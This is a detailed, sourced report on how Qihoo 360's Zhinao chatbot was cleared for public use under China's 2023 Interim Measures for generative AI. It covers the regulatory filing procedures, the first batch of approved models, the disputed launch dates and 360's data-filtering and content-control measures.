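# 360 Zhinao's approval under China's 2023 generative AI rules

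## The company, the model and the new rules, March to August 2023

360 Zhinao is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer written requests, and also the chatbot that runs on it. Its developer, Qihoo 360 (360 for short), is a Chinese company best known for antivirus software. Some English-language sources translate the name as "360 Smart Brain". The company opened Zhinao to the general public on 5 September 2023, as Qian reported in *China's IFlytek, 360 Release AI-Powered LLMs to Public* (2023). Three weeks earlier, China's first rules specifically for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, had taken effect. This report examines when and how the Chinese authorities cleared the model for public use, and what requirements 360 had to meet first. The press usually calls the clearance "approval", but the official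 term is "filing".

### Why a security company built a chatbot

Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong founded 360 in 2005, and its shares trade in Shanghai under the name 360 Security Technology. The company attracts users with antivirus software, a browser and a search engine, and sells advertising. Its annual report for 2023, *2023 年年度报告* (2024), lists 470 million monthly users for its desktop security products. Advertising and related internet services earned 4.5 billion yuan that year, about half of all revenue, while security earned 1.8 billion. Total revenue fell from 10.9 billion yuan in 2021 to 9.1 billion in 2023, and the company lost 2.2 billion in 2022. 360 blamed video platforms for drawing advertising away. It presented its language model as part of the remedy, saying that users would pay for AI features in the browser and other products, which would make the company less dependent on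 advertisers. It also wrote that people now wanted search engines to supply knowledge, where they had once used them to look for information. This gave 360 a defensive reason to build a chatbot too, since it owned a search engine.

That explanation came after the event, and Zhou gave a broader one at the time. In a livestream on 15 March 2023, according to Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Reveals Large Language Model Development Plan*, he promised individuals a search engine like Microsoft's new Bing and personal assistants. Small firms would get online software that ran on the model, and local governments and large companies would get models with 360's security functions built in. He wanted developers to look for uses while still working on the core algorithms, and compared the task to building China's J-10 fighter, whose designers could not wait for a finished engine before starting on the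 fuselage and radar.

### From prototype to closed beta

Two weeks later, on 29 March, Zhou showed a working model at a digital security forum. It did not yet have a name, and he stressed that it was a prototype, not a product release (Yicai Global, 2023). Someone in the audience asked how many goals Lionel Messi had scored for Argentina. The model gave 100, but the correct figure was 102. It gave the same answer when Zhou asked it to try again, according to the fuller account in Pandaily's *Qihoo 360 Founder Demonstrates Self-developed AI Language Model*. Zhou likened the model to a child and said that his team would take it back to the laboratory. It did better when asked why training of GPT-5 should pause, citing that day's reports of an appeal by Elon Musk and others for a six-month halt, so it was probably drawing on live search results as well as its training.

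Zhou said that Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI had released that month, and that 360 needed to close the gap within 24 months.

He demonstrated the model again on 26 April, this time showing that it could hold a conversation over several turns. By early June, 360 had embedded the model in its search engine and opened it for testing, according to World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023). At the formal launch in Beijing on 13 June, the company presented version 4.0 under the name 360 Zhinao. It could handle text, pictures, speech and video, and 360 had integrated it into its browser, search engine and security software, as Lv wrote in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* (2023). Much of the event was devoted to "digital humans", more than 200 artificial characters that users could talk to. One was a double of Zhou with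 its own private store of knowledge, according to Ma's *360 upped ante in AI large language model* (2023).

The June event did not open the chatbot to everyone. Individuals could apply on 360's website for a closed beta, a test restricted to accepted users, according to Li, writing for the news site Jiemian. Li gave the model's size as tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. (In its annual report the following April, 360 put it in the hundred-billion range.)

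By the launch in June 2023, Zhou had changed his mind about the competition. Lv quoted him as saying, "Domestic LLMs are already on a par with GPT-3.5", the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Li reported a milder claim, that Chinese models had caught up "in many aspects", and wrote that Zhou took back his remark of eleven weeks earlier that ChatGPT was two years ahead. Neither Lv nor Li reported a test score to support the new assessment, and Zhou made it while presenting a product, so it is best read as a founder's claim rather than a measurement.

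In another claim from that week, Ma reported that 360's model had been the first to pass an evaluation by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. That evaluation was separate from the clearance 360 later needed from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

### The April draft and the July text

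The CAC had published its first draft of the rules on 11 April, thirteen days after the Messi answer. The draft required companies to submit security assessments before they launched generative AI services to the public, as Ye reported in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services* (2023). The comment period closed on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. According to the order at the head of the final text, Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the CAC adopted the Interim Measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, the heads of the issuing bodies signed them on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. They were published on 13 July, so the public had not yet seen the adopted text when Zhou held his launch in June.

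The CAC had drafted the rules alone but issued the final text with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency); the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the National Radio and Television Administration. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, a set of questions and answers on the Fushun city government's website, lists false information, misuse of personal data and bias among the reasons for the rules, along with the wish to help the technology develop.

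The final text was much softer than the draft. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, reviewed the changes. The most important one for a chatbot concerns accuracy. The April draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and required providers to ensure the authenticity and accuracy of their training data. The July text required providers only to take effective measures to improve the data and the reliability of the output. A model that twice gave the wrong number of goals would have violated the draft as written, but under the final text its provider could argue that it was working to improve reliability.

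The final text also dropped several of the draft's stricter provisions. The draft had given providers three months to prevent a model from generating illegal content again after it was discovered, but the final text set no deadline. It also removed the duty to verify users' real identities, though Duan and colleagues warned that other internet rules might still impose it. The draft's own fines and its power to end a service permanently were removed too, according to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023). Where no other law supplied a penalty, the authorities would now first seek correction, and would suspend a service if the provider refused or the breach was serious.

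The final rules were also narrower in scope than the draft. They excluded organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They also required a security assessment only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, whereas the draft had required one for any generative AI product for the public. Jia and Wang (2023) also noted in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that the final text no longer explicitly required the assessment to come before launch.

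These last two concessions did little for a general chatbot. In August, two other Han Kun lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), advised clients in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* to read the phrase about public opinion broadly, since any service open to unspecified users might qualify. Although the word "before" had been dropped from the text, Qian reported in September that companies still had to submit security assessments and get clearance before releasing AI products to the public.

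The final text kept the political demands on content. Jia and Wang point out that it required services to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that incites subversion or damages the national image.

Zhou responded to the rules by pointing to business customers. He had already made this argument on 2 July, before the final text appeared, in a speech that Gao summarised in *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity* (2023). Zhou said that public models had too little knowledge of particular industries, that their output was not reliable enough, and that companies risked leaks by feeding them internal knowledge. He also said that models with hundreds of billions of parameters cost too much to train and run. He proposed smaller, specialised models that a company would run privately. Once the Measures were in force, he repeated the point in a comment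 on them, saying that the real opportunity "lies in the enterprise market" and welcoming the state's support for business uses. The comment appears in InvestHK's *"Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services" Officially Implemented*, a translated *Securities Daily* article.

The argument suited the new exemption, since a model that a company runs only for its own staff is not a service to the public. But 解 and 赵 cautioned that if a business customer used the model to serve the public, for instance in a customer-service bot, the authorities would probably still treat it as a public service. They also warned that a beta version was not automatically exempt, especially if it had many users. 360 was already testing Zhinao in its search engine and with individual applicants, so calling the service a test was not a safe way to avoid the Measures after 15 August.

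Regulations dating from late 2022 already applied to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. 解 and 赵 noted that a leading app store cited these regulations on 31 July 2023 when it removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services.

### Assessment, filing and "approval"

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. The algorithm filing enters an algorithm in the CAC's register, under rules that the authorities first wrote for recommendation systems such as news feeds. The service filing is a separate filing for the generative AI service itself. The CAC's provincial office and then its national office review and test the service before it receives a number, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou government's guide for local companies.

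Article 17 names the security assessment and the algorithm filing but not the service filing. 解 and 赵, writing on 22 August 2023, described the first two in detail and noted that no specific guidance on assessing generative AI had yet appeared. They did not mention a separate service filing, although the press reported the first completed ones nine days later. Some lawyers that summer called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0", according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, relied partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. One of those lawyers said that practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

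The Chinese term *bei'an* (备案) literally means putting something on record, and "filing" is an exact translation. The word fits the older algorithm register, where a company has ten working days after starting a service to submit its details. Bit Wise's sources regarded that step as largely a formality. For the service filing, however, officials test the model before the public can use it, and they can withhold the filing number until its behaviour satisfies them. Scholars have described the system in opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that many companies merely register their assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety.

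Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan on the substance, at least for public chatbots and practice in 2024. One lawyer added that a company cannot really fail, since it can adjust its model and try again, but some companies may keep doing so for a long time. 360 itself mixed the language of filing and approval. In its annual report, it wrote that Zhinao had "passed" the filing and that the Chinese models cleared by October 2023 had obtained *bei'an shenpi* (备案审批), roughly "filing approval".

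## What a provider had to show before opening to the public

The Interim Measures have 24 articles, and about a dozen of them put duties on the provider of a public chatbot. A company could prepare for some of these duties before launch, for instance by checking its training data and setting up a complaints channel. Others, such as removing illegal answers, arose only once people were using the service. Article 17 added procedures for officials to examine the service.

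### Content, data and users

Article 2 applies the Interim Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Duan and colleagues thought the exemption for non-public uses would help developers still doing research and businesses that wanted AI tools for their own staff. Article 22 limits the exemption by also counting as a provider anyone who supplies the service through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software use a model. A developer therefore does not avoid the rules by having another company run the chat interface.

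Article 4, which binds users as well as providers, requires content to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, damages the national image, or promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred. It also bans violence, obscenity and "false and harmful information". Other provisions in the article cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. On discrimination and accuracy it requires only "effective measures", so a provider can defend itself by pointing to its efforts, but the ban on political and other prohibited content has no such qualification.

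Articles 7 and 8 cover training data. A provider must use data and foundation models (general models that other models are built on) from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. It must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. If people label the data, marking examples for the model to learn from, the provider must write clear, workable labeling rules, train the labelers, and check samples of their work.

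Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, a role that earlier Chinese rules had distinguished from that of the platforms that carry content. A chatbot company is therefore responsible as a producer for its model's answers, even though users' questions prompt them. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it and remove it. It must then correct the model, for instance by further training, and report the matter to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report this too.

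Under Article 11, the provider may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user, or unlawfully pass them on. It must also handle people's requests to see, correct or delete their data. Article 12 requires it to mark generated images, video and similar content under the deep synthesis rules. Article 15 requires an easy way to complain, with a published procedure and a deadline for replies. Article 9 requires a service agreement with registered users, and Article 10 requires the provider to state whom the service is for and take steps against overreliance by minors.

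Under Article 19, inspectors could ask for the sources, scale and types of the training data, the labelling rules, and an explanation of how the algorithm works. They had to keep trade secrets confidential. For penalties, Article 21 refers to existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws had no applicable penalty, the authorities could issue a warning or public criticism and order the provider to correct the breach. Conduct that amounted to a crime remained subject to criminal law.

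### The security assessment and the algorithm filing

Article 17 applies to public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", but the Measures do not define the phrase. Two lawyers, 解 and 赵, looked for its meaning in rules from 2018, which list forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, short video, livestreams and similar services. The list also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for particular activities. A chatbot that answers one person at a time does not clearly fit this list. The lawyers advised reading the phrase broadly, based on experience of how officials applied it.

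Article 17 requires such a service to undergo a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", but does not name those provisions. At least two older sets of rules could have applied, and they worked differently. Under one set, from 2018, a company assessed itself when it launched a service, when new technology or rapid growth changed the service's influence, or when harmful information had spread. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) described these rules as increasing self-inspection without adding limits on what people could post. In practice, companies submitted the assessment report through a police website.

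The other set of rules dated from 2017 and covered new technologies in online news. Under these rules, the company also assessed itself first, but it then had ten working days to ask the national or provincial internet office to organise a separate assessment. The office could hire outside bodies to carry it out. According to Bit Wise, the nickname "security assessment 2.0" arose because the authorities were falling back on an older assessment of "new technology or new applications". The wording of Article 17 was loose enough to allow this.

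解 and 赵 described the assessments as substantial in practice, although there was still no guidance specific to generative AI. The assessments covered the company's organisation, staffing and internal rules, its data security, and the operation and maintenance of the service. Separate checks covered user accounts, the review of each type of information, and individual functions. The police and the industry ministry had their own assessments, and the lawyers could not tell whether the authorities would merge them. According to Jia Kai's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑*, national authorities first set out what an assessment of AI algorithms should examine, and by what standards, in February 2024. A company preparing to launch in August 2023 therefore had no published standard to meet.

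The algorithm filing was better defined. A company completed it in three parts through the CAC's online system, covering the company, the algorithm, and the product that used it. The CAC had to accept the company's own details before the other two parts could proceed. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report, and the text to be made public. Sheehan examined the CAC's user manual and reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the CAC also asked which datasets a company had used to train the algorithm and whether its input data contained biometric or identity information; the public saw only a fraction of the answers.

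By law, the CAC had 30 working days to process an algorithm filing. 解 and 赵 put the usual time at two to three months, because officials often asked for corrections. At that pace, a company that applied on 15 August, the day the Measures took effect, could expect its filing number in mid-October at the earliest. But the deep synthesis rules had required the same filing since January, so companies had reason to start sooner. The CAC had published its first list of deep synthesis filings, which included 41 algorithms, in June 2023.

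### The service filing

Neither Article 17 nor the official questions and answers on the Measures mention the service filing. Sheehan writes that the filing began as an informal back-and-forth between companies and regulators over whether a model was safe enough to release. Lawyers later interpreted the Measures as requiring it. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) lists "filing or registration" of the service among the duties the Measures impose.

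The Guangzhou guide gives the clearest account of the steps, but officials wrote it after the procedure had settled, so it may not match what the first applicants went through in 2023. A company first contacts the provincial internet office and obtains a form. It then prepares its documents, carries out its own assessment and sets up test accounts. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again. If it passes, the provincial office sends the case to the CAC, which conducts its own document and technical reviews. The company receives a filing number if it passes these reviews and has to start the filing again if it doesn't.

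Besides the form, the company submits its security assessment report, service agreement, privacy policy, labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and set of test questions. It must also supply test accounts with and without its additional content controls, so officials can see how much of the content restriction comes from the model itself and how much from the filters around it.

The procedure was still unsettled in 2024, when people interviewed by Bit Wise disagreed on whether the company or the CAC started it and whether provincial offices ran tests or only forwarded documents. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced the testing, but Bit Wise could not establish to whom. The interviewees agreed that the tests concentrated on content.

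### Zhinao under these rules

The Measures almost certainly covered the public version of Zhinao. Anyone in China could use the chatbot, which made it a service to the public under Article 2 and brought it within the broad reading of Article 17. 360 had also built the model into its search engine, which was open to anyone too. A copy installed for a client's own employees would be exempt. These conclusions are inferences from the text of the Measures and from lawyers' advice, not rulings by the CAC.

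Selling to businesses could also bring obligations beyond those in Article 22. The deep synthesis rules required an algorithm filing from companies that supplied the technology behind someone else's public service. Bit Wise found that Baidu, 360's larger rival in search, made two such filings for its ERNIE model, one for its consumer app and website and one for its business products. Industry insiders also told Bit Wise that officials sometimes required the service filing for products meant only for businesses. Zhou's preferred market was therefore more lightly regulated than public chatbots, but not always exempt.

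### A filing or a licence?

Companies could also need licences. Two weeks before the Measures took effect, Apple removed ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese app store. Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* reports that more than a hundred were removed and dates the removal to 1 August 2023, a day later than 解 and 赵 do. Apple told developers that the permits they needed included a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China’s App Store* (2023) cites a source close to regulators who gave another reason, that the apps' collection and use of data fell short of standards, and who expected their return to "take a long time". Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese company iFlytek, was back the morning after its removal.

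The ministry's licence was separate from the CAC's filing. Article 23 of the Measures requires providers to obtain any administrative licence that other laws demand. It uses the ordinary legal word for a licence, *xuke* (许可), while Article 17 uses *bei'an*, "filing". This difference in wording is one of the better arguments for treating the CAC's procedure as notification. Another is that Article 17 refers to the older algorithm rules, under which a company files after its service has started and the CAC must accept the filing if the documents are complete.

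Chinese legal scholars disagree about the status of the algorithm filing. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, Liu Tianlong (2025) sorts their views into four groups, which treat the filing as a licence, an official confirmation, a notification, or a purely factual act with no direct legal effect. Liu, a graduate law student, defends the fourth view. He argues that officials collect and archive information without granting or restricting any right, and that they check the papers only for form. This reasonably describes the algorithm register, but it does not fit a procedure in which officials question the model through test accounts. Liu also wants algorithm filings to face stricter review before launch, which would make them more like a licence.

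The argument that the filing requirement amounts to licensing rests on how regulators apply it. Sheehan notes that China keeps registers of everything from construction projects to car colours, and that these are explicitly not licensing systems. Regulators blurred that distinction in 2023 when they began withholding acceptance from generative AI models. The problem already existed in Chinese administration. Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, argued that a filing should give officials information without prohibiting the activity, but listed "filing-style licensing" among the abuses found in practice. How often officials held back a generative AI service is unknown, because the government publishes only successful filings.

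The two scholars whom Bit Wise contrasted agree about the procedure in the summer of 2023. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls China the "first and only country that has mandated a licensing requirement" for launching such services. Her remark about mere registration concerns the period "since late 2023", after Zhinao's launch. She also considers the requirement a light burden in practice, since it had not significantly kept major companies from offering public services. On this evidence, 360 effectively needed a licence, although the procedure was legally a filing.

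It is less clear whether the system later loosened. The lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 still described repeated testing before launch, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's account. Zhang and the lawyers may partly have been describing different companies. Under the Guangzhou guide, a public service that simply calls a model already on file needs only a "registration" and does not have to submit a security assessment report. This lighter route would not have helped 360, which was launching a new model of its own.

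## The first batch and Zhinao's launch, August to November 2023

On 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect, Chinese media reported that the first generative AI services had completed the service filing. The fullest lists published that day did not include Zhinao. Zhinao opened to the public on 5 September, and 360 later counted it among the first models to pass. News outlets disagreed about how many models were in the first batch and when Zhinao opened.

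### Eight models or eleven

Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* names eight developers in the batch. Five were in Beijing: Baidu (with ERNIE Bot), TikTok's owner ByteDance (Yunque), Zhipu AI (GLM), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Zidong Taichu) and Baichuan (a model of the same name). Three were in Shanghai: SenseTime (Ririxin), MiniMax (ABAB) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shusheng). Pandaily added that 360 Zhinao, iFlytek's Spark and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen were not included.

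An analyst at the broker Zheshang Securities listed the same eight developers that day. 刘 (2023), in *首批大模型备案成功，AI+应用落地持续推进*, relied on the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, which reported that Zhinao, Spark and Tongyi Qianwen would also open to the public and that more than ten Chinese models would complete the filing one after another. iFlytek had provisionally chosen 1 September for Spark, while 360 was still preparing its launch. The analyst wrote the note to recommend shares, including iFlytek's, so its optimism about the next clearances deserves some caution.

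The news site Jiemian (界面新闻) gave a higher number, 11. Its two-sentence report, *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations*, names four of the organisations: Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At the technology news site TMTPost, *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) put the first batch at "about 10", and *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (2024) put it at "more than eight".

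Jiemian may have reached its figure of eleven by adding Zhinao, Spark and Tongyi Qianwen to the eight. The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles*, published in January 2024, also used this wider count or a similar one, as it put Alibaba in the first batch. But Jiemian did not name its eleven models, so the matching total could be a coincidence. Even if Jiemian did count these three, it may have included models that were about to receive clearance.

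The totals reported the following winter fit the wider count slightly better. TMTPost wrote on 26 January 2024 that more than 40 models had passed. It named eleven cleared in November, fourteen cleared in January, and four whose developers had announced their filings by the end of 2023. Adding the original eight makes 37, and the three missing models would make 40. This is weak evidence, because TMTPost offered the four as examples and may have left out others. Reporters also numbered the batches differently. TMTPost called the January group the third, while Ye called it the fourth in *China approves over 40 AI models for public use*.

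The CAC did not publish a cumulative list of cleared services until April 2024. Until then, outsiders had to piece the batches together from press reports and company announcements, and companies were not always helpful. When TMTPost asked the phone maker Xiaomi in January about its AI assistant, Xiaomi said it was unaware of the clearance.

The figure of eight for 31 August is better supported, because Pandaily and 刘 both named every developer and treated Zhinao separately. Some sources may have used "first batch" more loosely to include models that passed within the next few days.

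Developers did not always launch their services on the day they were cleared. By 刘's count, only three of the eight developers, Baidu, Baichuan and SenseTime, had announced by 31 August that their services were open to everyone. Qian wrote on 6 September that five companies had fully launched their chatbots the previous week. According to Baidu's chief executive, ERNIE Bot had attracted more than six million users by then, so Baidu had a head start on 360.

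### The algorithm list of 1 September

The day after the first clearances, the CAC published its second list of deep synthesis algorithms. Trivium China's *Governing the ungovernable* (2023) counted 110 entries, including one for Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and described them as official licences. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* also described the list as including authorisation to offer AI chatbots to the public.

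Both descriptions blur the algorithm filing with the service filing. Baidu announced the opening of ERNIE Bot on 31 August, so it did not wait for the list to appear. Having an algorithm on the register was not enough for a chatbot launch either. Alibaba and iFlytek had algorithms on the first list in June, as Zhang (2023), in *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*, reported, but their chatbots were not among the eight cleared in August. (The June entries may have covered other products.)

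It is not clear whether Zhinao was among the 110 entries on the September list. As a public chatbot, it needed an algorithm filing as well as the service filing. An entry on that list would show that 360 had completed the algorithm filing by then, but would not give the date of the service filing. If the CAC left Zhinao off, the next list it could have appeared on was the third, published on 5 January 2024, four months after the launch.

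By August 2022, 360 had already filed the algorithm that 360 Search uses to find web pages matching a query. The CAC's list from that month, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), gives the filing number and names Beijing Qihoo Technology as the company responsible. The terms for Zhinao's developer platform (360, 2024) name the same company, spelled "Beijing Qihu Technology", as the operator. Any filing for Zhinao is therefore more likely to be under that name than under the parent company's.

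### Why 5 September is the better launch date

On Tuesday 5 September, Reuters published a two-sentence alert, *China’s 360 to open AI model to the public*. The alert cited the Securities Times, a state-backed newspaper, for the news about Zhinao, and added that iFlytek had opened Spark earlier that morning. A longer Reuters story by Ye that day, also citing the Securities Times, reported that both companies had released their models. The next day, Qian wrote that people had been given full access to Zhinao "yesterday".

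TMTPost gave a different date in its January 2024 article. It wrote that 360 had announced on 20 September that Zhinao would be open to the public "from that day forward". The article did not mention the earlier reports.

Zhinao probably opened on 5 September. Reuters and Yicai, which published Qian's article, reported the opening as it happened, whereas TMTPost mentioned it more than four months later in an article about other companies' models. The early reports are not fully independent, since both Reuters stories relied on the Securities Times and Qian did not name a source for the opening. Even so, if Zhinao had launched on 20 September, Qian would have been describing access that did not yet exist.

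Both dates could refer to real events if 360 made a second announcement on 20 September, perhaps about another product that used Zhinao. That would fit the gradual rollout described in 360 Security Technology's annual report. According to the report, the company connected Zhinao to its full range of products and opened it to the public in September 2023. It then added more than a hundred functions in stages, for writing, office work, research and development, management and customer service. But the report gives only the month, so it does not settle the question, and TMTPost described 20 September as the start of public access.

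The launch did not lift 360's shares, which closed flat at 11.06 yuan on 6 September. iFlytek's shares fell 0.9 percent, and shares in Baidu and SenseTime, which had opened their chatbots the week before, also fell.

### When 360 completed the filing

Clearance had to come before launch, so if 360 followed the rules, it had completed the filing by 5 September. It could not have done so before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, which leaves a three-week window.

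If the lists of eight were complete, the window is much shorter, because 360 would have received its clearance after the lists came out on 31 August and no later than Tuesday 5 September, with a weekend in between. iFlytek's timetable fits this only loosely. It had planned to open Spark on 1 September but opened it on 5 September, the same day as 360, so the two companies may have received clearance at about the same time. If Jiemian's eleven included Zhinao, 360 may already have had its clearance on 31 August and been preparing the service for release.

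360 Security Technology's annual report supports the wider meaning of "first batch". It describes Zhinao as *shoupi tongguo bei'an* (首批通过备案), "among the first batch to pass the filing", but doesn't give the filing's date or number. The company had an interest in being among the first, and Zhinao's opening five days after the initial eight clearances would make the description understandable even if it was not in that group. The report also uses *shoupi* for a separate test of conformity with technical standards, run under a national standards committee. Zhinao was among the first four Chinese models to pass that test, in results released in December 2023. That result did not affect whether 360 could open its chatbot in September.

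The annual report is also unreliable on the pace of clearances. It says more than 40 products had been cleared by October 2023, but on 6 November TMTPost put the total at about 20, including a new group of eleven, and it did not report a total above 40 until late January. 360 published its annual report in April 2024 and may have attached a later figure to an earlier month. The error is a reason not to use the phrase "first batch" to date Zhinao's clearance, though it does not cast doubt on the clearance itself.

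The CAC's cumulative list, the official place to check a filing, was first published on 2 April 2024, almost seven months after Zhinao opened. DataGuidance's *China*, a notice for lawyers, says the list includes the model's name, the company that filed, its territory and a registration number, but does not mention a filing date. News coverage of Zhinao's launch gives neither the number nor the date, so the day 360 obtained clearance remains unconfirmed.

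When it published the list, the CAC told providers to disclose the use of filed services prominently in their applications or on their product pages. Moonshot, a Beijing company whose model passed in November 2023, does this in its *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026), which covers the filings for both the models and the algorithms behind its Kimi chatbot.

### Qiyuan, the second model

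Two months after Zhinao opened, 360 obtained clearance for another model, Qiyuan. TMTPost's January article listed it among eleven models cleared on 4 November 2023, along with Moonshot's model, the delivery company Meituan's model, Ant Group's Bailing, Kingsoft Office's WPS AI and the education company TAL's MathGPT. TMTPost's short item of 6 November also counted eleven models but named only five companies, and 360 was not one of them. So of the two, only the January article identifies Qiyuan, and its launch date for Zhinao is doubtful.

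TMTPost did not explain why 360 filed a second time. The simplest explanation is that Zhinao's clearance did not cover every AI service 360 might offer. Other filings from the period suggest that officials dealt with services one by one. Alibaba's Quark model had its own filing, separate from Tongyi Qianwen. In January 2024 the company Frontis received clearance for two models at once, one for e-commerce and consumer goods and another for generating product and fashion images. Five other clearances that month were for new features in existing products, such as a tool on the recruitment site Zhaopin that rewrites users' résumés. The e-book company iReader had to file for a chatbot about books even though it relied mainly on Alibaba's cloud division for the technology.

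On this pattern, Qiyuan could have been a new model or a separate service built on Zhinao, and 360 could have needed a second filing in either case. The review of operations in 360 Security Technology's annual report describes specialised models for tax, medicine, insurance and government work, all based on Zhinao, and a security model trained on the company's data about attacks and viruses. The review does not mention Qiyuan.

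## 360's content-security measures and the stricter tests that followed

On 13 October 2023, five weeks after Zhinao opened to the public, Zhou told a national computer security conference how 360 meant to keep its output acceptable. He set out four principles for large models, which Sina Technology reported as "safe, good, credible and controllable". Huanqiu's *《人工智能大模型体验报告2.0》发布*, an earlier article about an August 2023 comparison of Chinese models, gives the same four principles as 360's guide for building models for business customers.

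Under the second principle, "good", Zhou said that 360 had developed a small specialised model to train the large one and monitor it. Training can make the large model less likely to write prohibited answers, and monitoring can catch any it still writes. Of the measures Zhou described, this one most directly served the content bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Sina's account includes no error rates and no date when 360 began using the small model.

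360 planned to launch an agent framework to make the model "controllable". This is software that lets a model carry out tasks and limits what it can do. Zhou spoke of it as a future product, so it was probably not part of the service that officials examined before September.

Article 4 requires only "effective measures" for accuracy, and 360 relied on its search engine. A model's knowledge stops when its training ends, but search can supply newer pages and a check on what the model has learned. According to Huanqiu, this addresses both outdated answers and hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The method is reasonable but incomplete, since the prototype that twice gave the wrong number of goals for Messi probably had access to search results too.

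Zhou also had a commercial interest in safety. He argued that specialised models inherit the safety problems of the general model they are built on, and that safety was the biggest obstacle to using large models in industry. 360 would therefore offer other firms its own system as a "security butler" that combined network and data protection, content guardrails, search and monitoring.

### Training data and platform terms

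The most detailed description of 360's data filtering is in *360Zhinao Technical Report* (2024), by the company's model team, but it covers 360Zhinao-7B, not the model behind the 2023 service. Anyone can download 360Zhinao-7B, which has seven billion parameters, fewer than either published figure for the 2023 service. The team may have prepared the larger model's data in a similar way, but the report does not establish that.

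The team began with web pages, discarding those from blacklisted sites (mainly pornographic, violent or fraudulent ones) and giving priority to sites that staff had reviewed and scored highly. It rated the remaining sites on their registration status, authority and past record, then filtered pages with a library of sensitive keywords. These steps, along with removing exact duplicates and pages in unwanted languages, cut the data by 12.66 percent.

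A second round of cleaning removed 53.65 percent of the text, including menus, advertisements and other junk. For this round the team labelled 60,000 samples by hand and trained a classifier to recognise good writing free of pornography and violence. The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers with a placeholder.

Most of this work was as much about improving the model as about complying with the law. The keyword library relates most closely to the political content rules, but the team did not say which topics it covered. Replacing phone numbers and addresses helps meet the Article 7 duty to handle personal information lawfully, although a search for such patterns will miss a person's name or medical history.

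360's terms for its developer platform, dated 20 November 2024, add a promise of "continuous automatic and manual" filtering of training data and a twelve-item list of banned content. Much of the list repeats Article 4, including its bans on subversion, ethnic hatred and obscenity. Other items go further and cover cults and "feudal superstitions", illegal assemblies, activities in the name of illegal organisations, and opposition to the constitution's basic principles. The last item covers anything else that Chinese law prohibits.

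Several other clauses correspond to duties in the Measures:

| Duty in the Interim Measures | Clause in 360's terms |
|---|---|
| Act against users who break the law, keep records and report them (Article 14) | 360 may restrict or permanently close accounts, keeps records of suspected offences and reports them as the law requires |
| Provide an easy way to complain, with a deadline for replies (Article 15) | An email address and a promise of "timely and effective measures", with no deadline |
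| Take steps against overreliance by minors (Article 10) | Minors need a guardian's written consent and supervision |
| Mark generated images, video and similar content (Article 12) | Users must prominently mark non-factual information that they publish |

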